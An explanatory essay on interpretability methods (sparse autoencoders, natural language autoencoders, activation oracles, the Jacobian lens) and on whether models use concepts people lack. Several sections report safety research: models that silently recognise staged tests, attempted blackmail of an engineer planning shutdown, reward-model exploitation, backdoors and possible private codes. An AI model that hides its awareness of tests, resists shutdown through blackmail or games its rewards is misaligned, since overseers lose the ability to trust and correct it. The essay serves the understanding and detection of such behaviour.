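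## Can an AI's internal states be put into words?

A mathematician can read any of the 17 million lines in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even if she never understands the whole, because the proof is written in Lean, a language that people designed. The code that a language model uses internally emerges during training without anyone designing it, and a researcher who prints out an activation sees thousands of unlabeled numbers. Much of what these numbers represent is presumably familiar to people, since the model uses them to finish rhymes, solve equations and answer questions about history.

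Researchers first tried to translate activations by splitting them into parts and naming the parts. More recently, they have trained other models to describe activations in English. These descriptions are much easier to read but harder to verify.

### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder treats an activation as a mixture. It is a small neural network that learns a large dictionary of features, each of which is a fixed list of numbers, and approximates every activation as a sum of a few of them:

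h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here h is the activation, each d is a feature from the dictionary, and each a is the amount of that feature in the mixture. Training rewards the network for getting close to h while keeping the amounts "sparse", meaning nearly all of them are zero. An autoencoder converts its input into another form and then rebuilds the input from that form.

The features don't come with names. To name feature 812, for example, a researcher or another AI model collects the passages in which it is strongest, and labels it "Golden Gate Bridge" if they all concern the bridge. The label is a guess, because a set of passages usually fits several descriptions, as the passing rabbit fitted several translations of "gavagai". The dictionary may also lack a feature for the thing the researcher is looking for. Even a complete list of the features in an activation, such as "bridge", "fear"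 and "fiction", wouldn't show how they are related.

The advantage of this method is that its output is unlikely to include anything the activation doesn't contain, because the network only adds up features.

### Training on a round trip

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that Anthropic introduced in May 2026. An NLA rebuilds an activation from an English description instead of a list of features. It consists of two models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor then predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone.

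Training adjusts both models to reduce the reconstruction error,

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / V.

V is the error the reconstructor would make if it ignored the description and always produced the average activation. If V is 10 and L is 3, the FVE is 0.7. A score of 0 means the description didn't help, and a score of 1 means the reconstruction was perfect.

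The reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the original activation. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to the best reconstructions.

This didn't work without preparation, because the verbaliser had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a "warm start", in which they gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, passages of text that broke off partway through and asked it to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. Opus 4.5 received no activations, so the NLA first learned from guesses based on the text alone. The warm start gave an FVE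 of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more informative on tests with known answers, such as identifying a user's occupation from hints in a conversation. Some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

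The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They applied the NLA to the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and its description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. This suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme.

To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the researchers subtracted one from the other:

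Δ = (activation from the edited text) − (activation from the original text).

Subtracting should cancel many of the reconstructor's mistakes, since most of the text is the same in both versions. They then added this difference to the model's real activation at the line break:

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where ‖h‖ and ‖Δ‖ are the lengths of h and Δ, and α sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough change, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and one version of the new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though the same step did work on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5.

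Another experiment makes it less likely that the researchers had merely pushed the model towards the word "mouse". Opus 4.6 was supposed to give a random odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty instead. When they added the resulting difference to the model's activations, it gave odd numbers far more often. The edit had changed how the model treated the formula, not just which word came next. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

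### Finding what a model does not write

NLAs are most useful when a model's activations contain something that its text leaves out. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the model began its reply in Russian, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples in the training data. This is some of the best evidence for NLAs, because the descriptions led to a fact that people could check without using NLAs.

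Anthropic also uses NLAs to examine its safety tests. One test puts a model in a staged situation where it could blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Good behaviour in such a test is less reassuring if the model has recognised the situation as staged, and models don't always write that they have. For one reply that expressed no suspicion, the NLA's description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

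To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's replies and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted a conversation as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that 16% of conversations in a test of destructive coding counted as aware, although the model never wrote that it was being tested. The figure was 26% for a popular set of programming problems and less than 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

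No one can directly verify what a model represents about being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. It rose when they altered the activations to strengthen the model's representation of being tested, and fell when they weakened that representation. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like ordinary requests, and the measure fell or stayed the same in every test.

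The exact percentages mean much less. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

of conversations. The grader also counted descriptions such as "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). A student can recognise the style of an exam question without believing that she is sitting an exam. In the blackmail test, the NLA even detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant part of the reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare tests with each other.

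Researchers also tested NLAs in an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study, and exploited them by, for example, adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor won if it discovered the single motive behind these habits. With an NLA but no access to the training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. One of those tools, sparse autoencoders, revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the general idea of exploiting a flawed reward.

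The NLA had an advantage in this game because its verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, whose weights already contained traces of the fictional study. When its descriptions mentioned the study, that information might have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights. An auditor who only wants to find the motive may not care which, but the source matters if the description is supposed to be a translation of the activation.

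### False details

NLA descriptions contain many confabulations. The description of the rabbit couplet, for example, quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt. In descriptions by the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about the theme of a text were correct, compared with 28% of claims about a particular person, place or other named thing and 24% of claims about finer details.

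The false claims are usually related to the truth. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The model itself may have associated the passage with that chronicle, in which case the claim would be wrong about the text but right about the activation. Nobody has a way to check this for individual claims.

Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for their general themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They also use the NLA to form hypotheses, which they test with other methods. For example, Opus 4.6 gave 491 as the answer to a sum, although its calculator had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator. The researchers then traced which features influenced the answer, and the results supported this explanation.

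Fraser-Taliente and his colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same with more training. It might be expected to fall, because deleting a true claim from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that when the method was repeated on three open models, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved.

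### Good reconstructions from false statements

Another team tested how much good reconstruction depends on true statements. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the guesses that Claude wrote for the warm start. In one version, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every guess. Training removed this sentence in fewer than 100 steps. The verbaliser had limited space, and a sentence that is always the same gives no information about a particular activation. When Claude instead expressed a love of Carthage throughout its guesses, training removed nearly all of that too.

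In the most important version, the team told Claude to write false statements related to the text. For an advertisement about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the NLA was trained, another Claude model checked its statements against 1,000 new passages and judged how many were true of the passage.

| Guesses used for the warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible statements after warm start | Plausible statements at the end |
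|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that learned from false statements rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary one, even though 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible. Training also made the ordinary NLA less truthful. The experiment used one small model and relatively little data, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more true statements. But that NLA has a lower reconstruction score (an FVE of about 0.61), so a better score doesn't mean a truer description.

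A few true words probably explain most of the reconstruction's accuracy. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes that last word, still reached an FVE of 0.67. The reconstructor can probably supply much of the rest, because it began as a copy of the same model's early layers. When it reads "exer" at the end of a description, it may process the fragment much as the original model did.

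False statements can also carry information if the errors are consistent. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "Portugal" for texts about Peru and "Norway" for texts about Japan. The reconstructor could learn this code and rebuild the activations perfectly, but a person reading the statements would get the wrong country every time. The reversed row of words, with "rask" translated as "road", came back unchanged from its round trip for the same reason.

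Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. A cloakroom ticket, for example, identifies a coat without describing it. They compare the problem to written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer.

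Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found the same difference in his results. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mainly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes, simple formulas that test for one chosen property, classified the same activations better.

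A description can also become more informative without improving its score. Suppose, for simplicity, that each activation is a single number and that one description fits four of them: 5, 5, 0 and 10. The reconstructor's best guess is their average, 5. More precise descriptions might distinguish the two 5s from the 0 and the 10. But the average of each pair is still 5, so the reconstructor's guess would not change and the verbaliser would get no reward for the extra precision. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* proves that the training method has this limitation in general.

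Changing statements one at a time may not reveal which ones matter, because the reconstruction can depend on the wording of a false claim, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes. Another researcher replaced the names, numbers and quotations in NLA descriptions with others of the same kind. This damaged the reconstruction about three times as much as changing the topics and style did, although roughly 90% of the original details had no basis in the text.

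That researcher then gave the verbaliser an extra reward for names and numbers that appeared in the text. The share of its names and numbers that did appear there rose from 12% to 42%, and reconstruction improved very slightly. Training can therefore improve accuracy without harming reconstruction, but it has to reward accuracy separately. This is possible for claims about a text, because people can check them by reading it. Nobody has a similar way to check claims about what the model represents.

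### Could the description become a private code?

The reconstruction error does not measure whether the description is in normal English. In early experiments without a warm start, some NLAs produced garbled text while their scores went up. The warm start prevents this at first, and an additional penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier writing style.

To test whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, whereas they should have failed if the reconstructor had relied on a secret pattern in the wording. The researchers still think enough training would probably produce a private code, and the writing did get worse as training continued.

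The test can't rule out a code in which "Portugal" stands for Peru, because a French translation would still contain "Portugal". The test shows that the reconstructor responds to the ordinary meaning of the words, but the text could be false when read that way.

### Asking an activation a question

Activation oracles are models that answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained them on tasks with known answers. For example, researchers can tell a model to discuss quantum mechanics in its next reply, take an activation from the conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about what the model will discuss. Other tasks include classifying texts and predicting the words around the activation.

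The main example uses a model trained to play Taboo, a game in which one player gets another to guess a secret word without saying it. Given the model's activations, the oracle identified both the game and the secret word, "tree".

A correct answer can be misleading. If the model's clues mention leaves and a trunk, anyone who reads them will guess "tree". *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone. Researchers would then learn nothing from the oracle that they couldn't learn by reading the conversation.

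Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied NLAs to similar Taboo models in a way that may reduce this problem. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the model that had learned the secret word, and had an NLA describe the difference. The subtraction should remove much of the information about the text that the two models' activations share. For most of the Taboo models, the description revealed the secret word.

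Oracles are convenient when a researcher knows what to ask, but the question can suggest an answer. If she asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, an oracle may say yes just because that is plausible. An NLA explanation that mentions Russian is stronger evidence, because no question suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and his colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by 10 percentage points. When asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

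A deeper problem with both methods is that the model writing the words is a capable language model, so it may infer something likely from what the activation contains and report it as if the activation contained it. A sparse autoencoder or linear probe can't reason this way, so it is a useful check on the more fluent methods.

### The part that a model is ready to say

A model may be unable to put some of what an activation contains into words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which tries to separate the part a model is ready to put into words from the rest.

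Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model says, either immediately or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to find each word's usual relationship with the activation, whatever the context. Leaving out a scaling step, the calculation is

scores = W × J × h,

where h is the activation, J is the average effect of that layer's numbers on the last layer's, and W converts the last layer's numbers into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

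When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Similar swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a set of 50 two-step questions.

The researchers call the contents of the lens the J-space. At any point it holds at most a few dozen word patterns, which account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Typically, only 6% to 7% of the variance in the representation of a single concept, such as a sport or a country, lies inside it. Yet that small part has most of the influence on what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and swapped in the representation of another.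 The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the part inside the J-space, compared with 5% when they swapped only the much larger part outside it.

### What happens outside it?

The rest of an activation may still contain information that people can understand. Language models can keep the lines of a text to a consistent width, which requires tracking how many characters each line contains. While the model was continuing such a text, the lens showed no numbers, and changing the J-space patterns for numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties did not affect where the model ended its lines. But when the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same change turned the model's answer from 46 to 65.

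The line's length was therefore outside the J-space when the model used it automatically, though any person could put it into words. In this research, "verbalisable" means that the model is ready to say something, not that a human language can express it.

Much of a model's processing happens automatically in this way. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that a model with the strongest contents of its J-space removed still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning questions fell almost to zero. The sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space mostly concern grammar and similar routine tasks. A large share of the variation in the 90% may therefore have little to do with anything a person would want to know.

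It also means that asking a model to explain itself can reveal only part of what it does. People can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules, and a linguist who studies their speech can often state them better. NLAs may similarly reveal things the model would not report. They recover 60% to 80% of the variance in activations, far more than the J-space contains, although the NLA and J-space figures come from different models and layers. But the reconstructor may fill in grammar and bookkeeping that the description doesn't mention.

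The lens provides an independent check on the results about safety tests. When Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed these and related patterns, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none of 180 with the patterns intact. Its representation of the situation as fake therefore affected its behaviour, which a description alone could not have shown.

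The lens could still miss a harmful habit if the model had practised it until it became automatic. NLAs might miss things too, and Fraser-Taliente and his colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. A model may respond to the trigger without being able to say what it is, and an NLA that began as a copy of the model might have the same difficulty, even when other methods can detect the trigger.

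The lens also depends on the model's vocabulary. It shows "prompt injection", a type of attack on AI systems, as two separate words, so a reader has to realise they belong together. If a concept has no name in any language, the lens might show several loosely related words or nothing recognisable. Some of its readings make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or meaningful content they have failed to recognise.

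## What if a model relies on concepts that people lack?

Some concepts that a language model uses may have no name in any human language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that this is common. They picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping circles.

Networks that classify photographs develop some concepts that people also have, such as "wheel" and "car window", on their own because these concepts help them recognise cars. Other concepts belong only to the machine. AlphaGo may have used one in 2016, when it played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that surprised expert players, and went on to win the game. Hewitt and his colleagues suggest that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern on the board that people had no concept for.

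People and models may also share fewer concepts than they appear to. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a neural network that tracked whether a piece of writing was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and his colleagues would give it a new name, because the word "sentiment" encourages people to assume that the network's concept matches their own.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide the concepts that only machines have into two groups. People could learn some of them with effort, translation or a good explanation. The rest, called alien concepts, affect the model's behaviour, but nobody could put them into human terms. Curved space-time was learnable in 1850, but nobody at the time could have distinguished it from an alien concept.

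Even establishing that a model has a particular concept is hard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose a researcher thinks that a pattern of activations represents fur. The pattern should appear when a photo shows fur. The network should get worse at recognising animals when she removes the pattern. And if she adds it while the network processes a photo of a car, the network should become more likely to treat the car as furry. But to run the first test, she has to sort photos by whether they show fur, and she wouldn't know how to do that if she lacked the concept.

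### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

If a model relied mostly on concepts that people lack, researchers could have perfect instruments and still not understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the view that people do not face this problem. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that the intelligence has "implicit explanatory knowledge" and falls within some "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of its important behaviour. The condition about knowledge seems meant to exclude systems that have only memorised answers. The principle is similar to Deutsch's explanatory universality, and both assume that people can use tools and take unlimited time.

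If only the strong form were false, researchers could still do useful interpretability work. They could explain most of a model and mark the gaps, much as doctors work without understanding everything about the body. If the weak form were false, they couldn't do even that, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think they should consider working on something else. But the principle is a conjecture. They give no argument that either form is true, and leave proof or refutation to future work.

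Even if the weak form is true, it might not be very reassuring. A model's attempts to deceive its users might be a tiny share of what it does, so people could understand "most" of its behaviour and miss the part they were worried about. How much they understand also depends on the precision they need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". An explanation good enough for adjusting a chatbot's tone may be far too rough for an engineer who has to guarantee that the chatbot never does something dangerous.

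### What would make the principle testable?

Nobody can test the principle without a definition of explanatory complexity classes, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't give one. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by how much time or memory it takes to solve them. Explanatory complexity classes would have to sort minds in some similar way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope for a result like Turing's that would show that any mind in a class could understand any other mind in the same class.

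A useful definition of the class couldn't refer to human understanding. If the class meant "minds that people can understand", the principle would be true by definition, and nobody could learn anything about an actual model from it. Researchers would also need a way to check whether a particular model belonged to the class, and whether people did.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest requiring that the length of an explanation grow more slowly than the number of parameters in the model, and that it not depend on how many inputs the model might receive. If the length grew in proportion to the square root of the number of parameters, a model 100 times as large would need an explanation only 10 times as long. Researchers could measure how the length grows by explaining increasingly large models to the same standard.

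Slower growth isn't enough, however. Suppose a model with n parameters needed an explanation of n⁰·⁹ words. A model with a trillion parameters would then need

(10¹²)⁰·⁹ = 10¹⁰·⁸ ≈ 63 billion words,

which would take about 480 years to read at 250 words a minute, without a break. The principle allows people unlimited time, so it could be true of this model and still be useless to anyone who wanted to understand it.

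The principle is also easier to support than to refute. Every model that people came to understand would be evidence for it, but a failure to understand one might only mean that nobody had found the right explanation yet. As with the 200-terabyte proof, people may never be able to show that no short explanation exists.

### Coining words for machine concepts

Hewitt and his colleagues propose that people invent words for machine concepts, as they invented "doomscrolling" once they needed it. Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and gives it an embedding, which can start as a copy of an ordinary word's. The researchers then write prompts that use the word, such as a request for a recipe followed by "Give me a response you think is" and the new word. For each prompt they collect one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training changes only the numbers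 in the new embedding, to minimise

average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where x is a prompt containing the new word, y⁺ is the answer that shows the concept, and y⁻ is the other answer. L is a penalty that falls as the model becomes more likely to give y⁺ and less likely to give y⁻. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the word.

They tried this on Gemma, a small Google model. When they asked for answers of 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, Gemma never produced the right length. It often did when they replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word. When they asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right answer, compared with 69% for ten truly random guesses. A second new word, meant to stand for variety, made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

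The researchers used both of these words to teach a machine a human concept. Only one experiment went in the other direction. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, and trained a word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for "extremely" good answers in this new sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. In response to the second request, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu on the grounds that it might be unsafe. This did reveal that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, but people already have the concept of "not a refusal".

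A new word also has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. Hewitt and his colleagues give the example of a word for the exact position of the chairs around someone's table, which nobody would need twice. The word "thing" is easy to reuse but says little about what it refers to. In chess, a complete record of a program's calculations for one move describes that move perfectly but doesn't help with any other, while "it will sacrifice pieces for a better position" applies to many games but rarely predicts a move. Chess players' terms, such as "fork" (one piece attacking two others at once), fall in between.

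Hewitt and his colleagues accept that a long description in ordinary English may always be possible in place of a new word, but point out how awkward life would be without the word "house", which people can also combine into "houseboat". That is a good reason to coin words, but the reason is convenience. A concept that can be described in ordinary English was never alien, and a word for one that can't be would be something like the Martian word, which people can repeat without understanding.

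### Does controlling a model mean understanding it?

A user can get short answers from a model by using a new word, without knowing what the word "means" to the model. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts on a newer version of Gemma, then had the model list synonyms for each word and answer a questionnaire about it. A larger model turned the questionnaire answers into an instruction. The researchers tested a synonym or instruction by using it in place of the new word and measuring how far the answers moved from Gemma's normal behaviour towards the training examples.

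| What the word should produce | New word | Instruction from the questionnaire | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% ("unmatched") |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% ("small") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% ("solitary") |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 25% |

A score of 100% means that the answers matched the training examples. Gemma had never received a description of the new words, so it is impressive that the instructions worked so well. But a word can control a model's answers even when the model describes it wrongly. The word for frequent use of "like" worked perfectly, yet Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". This is probably because the researchers had copied the word's initial embedding from "single".

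In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that produced single-sentence answers, and its list included "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because both models treat it as a request for brevity, but people don't.

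"Lack" passes the researchers' check easily, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a definition. The check measures whether a phrase has the right effect on a model, not whether it teaches a person anything. To test understanding, an examiner could show a person pairs of new answers and ask which answer in each pair Gemma would score higher. If the person could tell without running the model, they would have learned Gemma's concept of a good answer. A word that has the right effect on the model might help them learn it, because they could combine the word with others and see what changes, much as children learn "spicy" by trying different foods. But being able to use the word would not show that they had learned the concept.

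### Would different minds settle on the same concepts?

People would need few new words if machines arrived at human concepts by themselves. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth developed, predicts that they largely will. *Natural Abstraction*, a page on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, describes his version as three claims: most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference far away from it, human concepts usually pick out the small part that does, and many kinds of mind will learn to use that part. For example, a room contains far more molecules than anyone could track, but someone deciding whether to wear a jumper only needs to know the temperature.

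Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different hidden variables to make them. Alice's variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The first line means that once Alice knows Λ, she can learn nothing more about either observation from the other. The second line means that she can work out Λ from either observation alone. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas that has reached equilibrium, the temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately.

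If Λ is natural, Bob can calculate it from his own variable, as long as his variable also explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Any such variable must reflect everything the two observations have in common, including Λ. If Λ is not natural, Bob is not guaranteed to be able to calculate it. His hidden variable might just be X₁ or X₂, so Alice can be sure that Λ is translatable only if it can be calculated from each observation alone.

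Some situations have no natural latent. Suppose Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000. The coin's exact bias explains everything the two batches have in common, but she can't work it out from either one. She can usually tell from either batch whether the coin favours heads, but that doesn't explain everything the batches share, because 900 heads in one would still suggest about 900 in the other.

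Wentworth and Lorell offer some evidence that minds do converge in practice. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all its possible meanings before hearing it. Engineers can also join parts of different neural networks together and get something that works. (The similarity scores behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis are more disputed.)

The theorem is less reassuring about advanced AI than it sounds, because it applies only if Alice and Bob agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂. A machine is most likely to have concepts that people lack where it predicts things they can't. Hewitt and his colleagues accept that machines became easier to communicate with as they approached human ability, but expect communication to get harder again as machines surpass it.

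People may also be able to calculate a concept without understanding it. A million closely related trees have nearly the same DNA, so the shared sequence is a natural summary of what they have in common, but nobody could keep it in mind. In *Natural Abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's research, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separated the claim that many minds learn similar concepts from the claim that his mathematics describes those concepts. Either could be true without the other. They also objected that several key claims lacked theoretical support. Wentworth largely agreed, and conceded that he had been too quick to assume that natural summaries would be small.

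### Patterns that people do not notice

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it would be a miracle for neural networks to predict new cases so well if their concepts matched nothing in the world. But a concept can match something real that people never notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this with small photographs of ten kinds of thing, including dogs, cats and ships. They picked a new label at random for each photo and altered its pixels until a network classified it under that label. A photo classified as a cat, for example, might still look to people like the same dog as before. They then trained a second network on the altered photos with their new labels.

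Nearly every label in the collection looked wrong to a person. Yet the second network correctly classified 63% of unaltered photos, compared with 95% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing. The faint patterns that led the first network to label an image a cat must therefore also occur in real photos of cats.

However, Preetum Nakkiran soon showed that some alterations fool a network without containing any pattern that helps it with real photos. People may also be able to perceive the patterns to some extent. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two faintly altered copies of the same photo and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People were slightly more likely than chance to pick the copy that had been altered to make a network classify it as a cat. Even when people don't notice a pattern, they may be able to learn about it, just as they have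 learned about ultraviolet light.

Language models can also pick up patterns that look meaningless to people. Hewitt and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Alex Cloud and colleagues, who told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on these lists, and the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. This generally didn't work between models with different origins, so the pattern depended more on the particular model than on anything in the world. That is some evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. However, people can easily understand a preference for owls, even though they couldn't detect it in the numbers.

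### Measuring what is left over

The most useful evidence about the weak form of the principle would be the share of a model's behaviour that human-readable explanations can account for. Researchers can estimate something like this by replacing a layer's activations with versions rebuilt from an explanation, and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Suppose its prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 if they delete the activations, and is 2.4 with the rebuilt ones. The explanation then recovers

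(10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0) = 95%

of the model's performance.

The missing 5% may contain most of what separates a good model from a mediocre one. In 2024, OpenAI researchers rebuilt GPT-4's activations using a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. With the rebuilt activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The calculation also fully counts features that nobody can name, and false descriptions that allow a good reconstruction.

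Judging explanations by hand avoids this problem but is much slower and more subjective. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers and reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Methods have improved since, but neither kind of figure measures how much people could understand with the best possible explanation, which is what the weak form is about.

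The unexplained parts of a model might consist of concepts that people lack, but they might also reflect the limits of the tools. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is designed to find only concepts that take the form of a fixed list of numbers. If a model stores the days of the week in some other way, the autoencoder may miss these familiar concepts. Some of the unexplained parts may also be noise, or thousands of memorised details with no general concept behind them.

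Researchers have faced this ambiguity before. Some methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer, and in 2018 critics found that some of these highlights looked much the same whether or not the network had been trained. Most people took this as a sign that the methods didn't work. Hewitt and his colleagues raise the possibility that the highlights differed in ways that neither people nor their measurements could detect. That could be true, but people could defend any failed method this way.

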